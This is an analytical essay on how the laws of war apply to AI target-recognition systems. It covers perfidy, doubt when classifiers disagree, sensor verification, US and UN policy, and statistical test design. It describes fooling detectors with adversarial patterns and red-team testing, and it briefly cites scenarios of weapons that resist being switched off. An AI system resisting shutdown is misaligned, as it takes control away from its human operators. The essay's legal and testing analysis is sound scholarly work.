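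Article 37 prohibits only deception that amounts to perfidy, which means inviting an enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, with intent to betray that belief. Soldiers who pose as civilians to get close enough to shoot commit perfidy if they kill, injure or capture someone that way. Merely riding in a white van may not meet this definition, though Article 44 separately obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while attacking or preparing to attack. Article 39 forbids using the enemy's emblems or uniforms in an attack or as a shield.

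The drafters of 1977 could not have foreseen computed patterns that mislead software. A pattern that makes a detector miss a tank works as camouflage, but one that makes it label the tank "ambulance" comes closer to feigning protected status, even though a person looking at the tank would not be fooled. The article refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, and its text does not settle whether misleading software counts. Under Article 51, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians.

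The protocol bound 174 states in 2023, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023) by Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy. They include Russia and Ukraine but not the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan or Türkiye. Customary law, which grows out of states' general practice, also binds countries outside the protocol, and it includes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. In 2004, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that the presumption for persons is also customary. The United States accepted the wording of the presumption for objects in a separate treaty on mines, and its government told the Senate in 1997 that the rule was already customary for all weapons.

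### How much doubt stops an attack

The American position on persons has changed. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. An earlier version of the Manual warned that a presumption could encourage fighters to hide among civilians, as Nasu and Watts recall in another post on Articles of War. Since July 2023, the Manual has instructed commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

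The revised Manual still allows attacks when commanders have "some doubt", provided that they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and try to reduce the risk to civilians. Schmitt agrees, and argues that the drafters of the protocol did not intend every doubt, however slight, to rule out an attack. In the *Galić* case of 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether it was reasonable for the attacker, given the circumstances and the information available, to believe that the target was a combatant. The British military manual refers to "substantial doubt", and the United States has required "near certainty" for some counterterrorism strikes.

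None of these phrases corresponds to a confidence score. Schmitt rejects a fixed threshold because what is reasonable depends on the time available, the danger to the attacker's own forces and the harm a mistake would do. A threshold set before a mission cannot reflect any of these.

Lawyers also differ on whether a valuable target justifies accepting more doubt. The protocol's two presumptions do not mention value, which supports the strict view that value never lowers the standard of proof. Schmitt argues that value does lower it, and the Manual lists the expected military advantage among the relevant circumstances. This reasoning would justify firing at objects that are probably civilian if it were taken as far as the earlier threshold formula allows. But Schmitt also requires the attacker to reasonably conclude that the target is a military objective, which should rule that out.

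### Whether disagreement counts as doubt

The case for treating disagreement between systems as legal doubt starts with the wording of Article 50, which applies "in case of doubt" but doesn't specify who must have the doubt or how strong it must be. If one system labels the pickup military and another labels it civilian, at least one is wrong.

Suppose each system classifies 90 percent of military vehicles and 90 percent of civilian ones correctly, and their errors are independent. The report of "military" multiplies the odds that the pickup is military by 9, and the report of "civilian" divides them by 9, so the two cancel out. If 1 percent of vehicles on the road are military, the chance that the pickup is military is still 1 percent after both reports. Even under the American rule, the commander would have to presume that the pickup is protected, because the two reports together do not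 indicate that it is military.

The opposing argument is that the legal duties fall on people. Article 57 places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the *Galić* test concerns what such a person could reasonably believe. A commander may have good reason to discount one of the systems, for example because trees block the radar's view. If the system that reports "military" is right 99 percent of the time and the one that reports "civilian" only 60 percent, the two reports together still multiply the odds that the vehicle is military by 66. If half the vehicles are military, the probability that this one is military would be almost 99 percent.

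A rule barring an attack whenever models disagree would also have absurd results. If an army used five independent models that were each right 90 percent of the time, the rule would bar attacks on 41 percent of enemy tanks, because at least one model would mislabel each of those tanks. Adding a sixth model, however poor, could only increase that share. The rule would give no protection when all the models made the same mistake, and an army could avoid the rule by using only one model.

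The second argument is the better reading of who has to decide, but a commander still cannot ignore the conflict, because it is part of the information available. Its weight depends on what the labels mean and how reliable each system is. A conflict between "T-72" and "T-90" hardly matters if both labels describe a lawful target, but one between "military truck" and "car" matters a great deal if the two systems are of similar quality and nothing explains the conflict. A commander who saw the second kind of conflict and fired without checking further would struggle to defend that decision as reasonable, unless waiting was dangerous.

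When activating an autonomous weapon, a commander has to judge how it will handle future disagreements between its algorithms. That requires knowing beforehand how often the algorithms disagree, about which objects, and what the weapon does when they do.

### Whether a second sensor must be consulted

A drone that carries only the visible-light system cannot detect a conflict between the two systems, but a surveillance drone overhead may carry the thermal system, which labels the pickup a car. The duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target could require someone to ask for the thermal system's result.

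Article 57 does not define "feasible" or mention sensors. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an entry in a legal reference work by a NATO-accredited research centre, states the general rule that a higher risk to civilians calls for more care. But Schmitt notes that feasibility depends partly on military factors, including the safety of the attacker's own forces, and that an option which sacrifices military advantage is not legally feasible. Queguiner argues that the rules on precautions set clear standards despite their flexible wording, which is necessary because some mistakes are inevitable.

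If the thermal drone can send its result within five seconds and the pickup threatens nobody, checking that result first seems clearly feasible. If the suspected vehicle is a rocket launcher about to fire and the nearest thermal drone is ten minutes away, the duty almost certainly does not require waiting. Many cases will fall in between, such as when the drone's radio link is jammed half the time.

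Using another copy of the same network as a second check would satisfy a checklist but do little to verify the target. A different sensor, or a person who has not seen the first label, is a better check.

The duty to verify also limits an army's ability to avoid legal doubt by hiding its second system's conflicting outputs from the commander. If the thermal label is available and checking it is feasible, leaving it off the screen is no excuse. The duty is less effective against an army that never buys a second sensor, since there is then no thermal label to check. Weapons review under Article 36 provides an earlier opportunity to ask whether one sensor is enough for the intended use.

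### American policy and the UN talks

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 of 2023 requires American autonomous weapons to be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", according to a copy annotated by CNAS (2023), a Washington research organisation. The directive also requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, a provision that was new in 2023. These provisions do not mention conflicting outputs, though an audit would be much more useful if the weapon stored the output of every algorithm. The Pentagon's review of the directive may change these requirements.

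The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is mainly a plan to adopt AI faster. No public account of the strategy seems to describe a rule for cases where algorithms contradict each other.

The UN expert group adopted its text in September with the agreement of 128 countries, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Earlier drafts required the components of an autonomous weapon to be "functionally integrated", but the final text refers to "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".

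In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari explains why the change matters. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may validate it and a third machine may attack it, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Under the looser wording, all of them could count as parts of one weapon system and might need legal review. If Sari is right, the thermal drone and the visible-light drone could legally belong to the same weapon, even if neither receives the other's labels. A reviewer would have good reason to ask what happens when those labels differ.

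According to the chair's summary, given in a session transcribed by the United Nations, the rest of the group's text calls for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. It also requires that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. That requirement is the most relevant to conflicting outputs, because nobody can predict a weapon's effects without knowing how it resolves them. However, neither the description of the weapons nor the chair's summary mentions such conflicts. Türkiye put on record its view that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standards.

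The review conference that ended on 21 November did not start treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. But the conference works by consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. Løvold blames both countries in the title, but describes only Russian objections to the final wording in the account of the last night. For now, existing law still governs doubtful targets.

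### What a test would need

A legal reviewer needs evidence about the particular weapon, and a single accuracy figure leaves out most of what the law requires. Suppose testers show two systems the same 1,000 vehicles, and each system must decide which are enemy vehicles. The results below are invented.

| Vehicles | Number | System A wrong | System B wrong | Both wrong | Systems disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
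| Enemy | 800 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Civilian | 150 | 15 | 45 | 10 | 40 |
| Friendly | 50 | 45 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 45 | 110 |

Both systems are 90 percent accurate, but A would report 45 of the 50 friendly vehicles as enemy vehicles, and B would do the same with 45 of the 150 civilian vehicles. The disagreement rate of 11 percent shows that the systems are not interchangeable, and the breakdown shows which groups each would endanger. The "both wrong" column lists the 25 civilian and friendly vehicles that would be exposed to attack even under a rule requiring both systems to agree.

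To produce such a table, testers have to give every system the same scenes. If the systems use different sensors, all the sensors must record at the same moment, because a truck that has cooled for an hour looks different in a thermal image. The true labels should come from the test staff's record of where they placed each vehicle. If annotators take the labels from the visible-light images, they may miss the truck under the net, and the thermal system's correct report would then count as a false alarm. Testers also need to set the rules for matching boxes and labels in advance, and to keep every output, including scores below the threshold and reports that nothing was found.

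The choice of test scenes matters as much as the records. Colijn and Podar (2025) note in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that developers commonly split a single dataset at random into training and test sets. A better test holds back whole sites, seasons and viewing angles from training. A random split would have hidden the radar networks' steep loss of accuracy in new kinds of scene. Testers can also check for shortcuts by running the systems on images with the vehicles removed.

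Colijn and Podar add that conditions change during a war, for instance when an army introduces new uniforms. They argue for stricter regulation, and some of their scenarios, such as weapons that resist being switched off, go well beyond target recognition, but their point about changing data is sound.

Finally, the test needs an opposing team that tries to fool the systems. This team could receive a copy of the systems, a fixed budget and several weeks to build nets, decoys and patterns. After each round the developers could respond, and the opposing team could try again. The test report should give the results for each round separately, along with the share of objects that fooled all the systems at once. Averaging these results with those from ordinary scenes would hide the effect of deception, because the average would depend mostly on how many ordinary scenes the testers included.

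An army can write such requirements into its contracts. On the UN disarmament office's page for the 2026 talks (UNODA, 2026), the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes procurement as the phase in which armies carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

A system that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them in use. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is

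(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

Testers usually accept a 5 percent risk of being misled by luck. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *np* = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were higher than 3 ÷ *n*, a perfect result would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. No failures in *n* trials therefore supports a failure rate below about

3 ÷ *n*

To support a claim that its failure rate is below 0.1 percent, a system needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. It needs about 4,700 trials if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

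Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent may be too high, because on the road with 990 civilian vehicles it would mean about one civilian vehicle reported as military. The stricter limit worked out earlier for that road was one false alarm per 2,000 civilian vehicles. To support that limit, a test would need about 6,000 civilian vehicles and no false alarms.

The required number of trials applies separately to each kind of failure and each condition. If A had labelled all 50 friendly vehicles correctly, the result would only support the claim that its failure rate is below about 6 percent. Testing civilian and friendly vehicles in four types of terrain and at three viewing angles involves 24 combinations, which at 3,000 trials each requires 72,000 trials.

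The trials must also be independent, and frames from the same video are not. A camera that films one parked truck for 100 seconds at 30 frames per second produces 3,000 images but little more evidence than a single trial. The European STORE footage has 3,316 frames from 80 videos. A perfect score on it would support a failure rate below 0.1 percent if each frame counted as a trial, but only below nearly 4 percent if each video did. The right limit is between the two, probably closer to 4 percent.

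### Why deception and updates weaken the result

The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that the objects a system meets in use resemble a random sample of those in the test. An enemy who chooses what the system will see breaks that assumption. Suppose a detector misses trucks only if they have a certain paint pattern, which appears on one truck in 10,000. The detector has a 74 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the enemy discovers the pattern and paints every truck with it, the detector will miss them all. The test result was correct for the trucks as they were painted at the time, but it sets no limit on the failure rate against an enemy who looks for weaknesses.

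More random trials would not solve this, because they measure how common a weakness is, and an enemy can exploit even a rare one. Tests with an active opponent are more informative, although they too show only what one team could find with its time and budget. Any failure they uncover proves that a weakness exists, but a better-resourced enemy may still succeed if the team finds none.

A software update changes the system itself, and the 3,000 trials tested only the old weights. Running both versions on the same images gives a limit, since the new version can be wrong only where the old one was also wrong or where the two differ:

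new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + disagreement rate between versions

If the old version's rate is below 0.1 percent and the two versions disagree on 1 percent of vehicles in unlabelled video from the front, the new version's rate could be as high as 1.1 percent. This calculation is valid only if the old version's rate is still below 0.1 percent at the front.

Testers can easily repeat the original 3,000 trials if they kept the recordings. But once developers have seen those scenes and corrected the software's mistakes on them, success on them is weak evidence that the software will succeed on new ones. An army that receives an update every month and wants fresh evidence for each version would need 36,000 new trials a year for a single condition.

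Article 36 applies to a "new weapon" but does not define when a software change makes an existing weapon new. A sensible reading would require another review whenever an update materially changes which objects the weapon will attack. The rate at which the old and new versions disagree measures that change directly, provided the comparison includes civilian and friendly vehicles.
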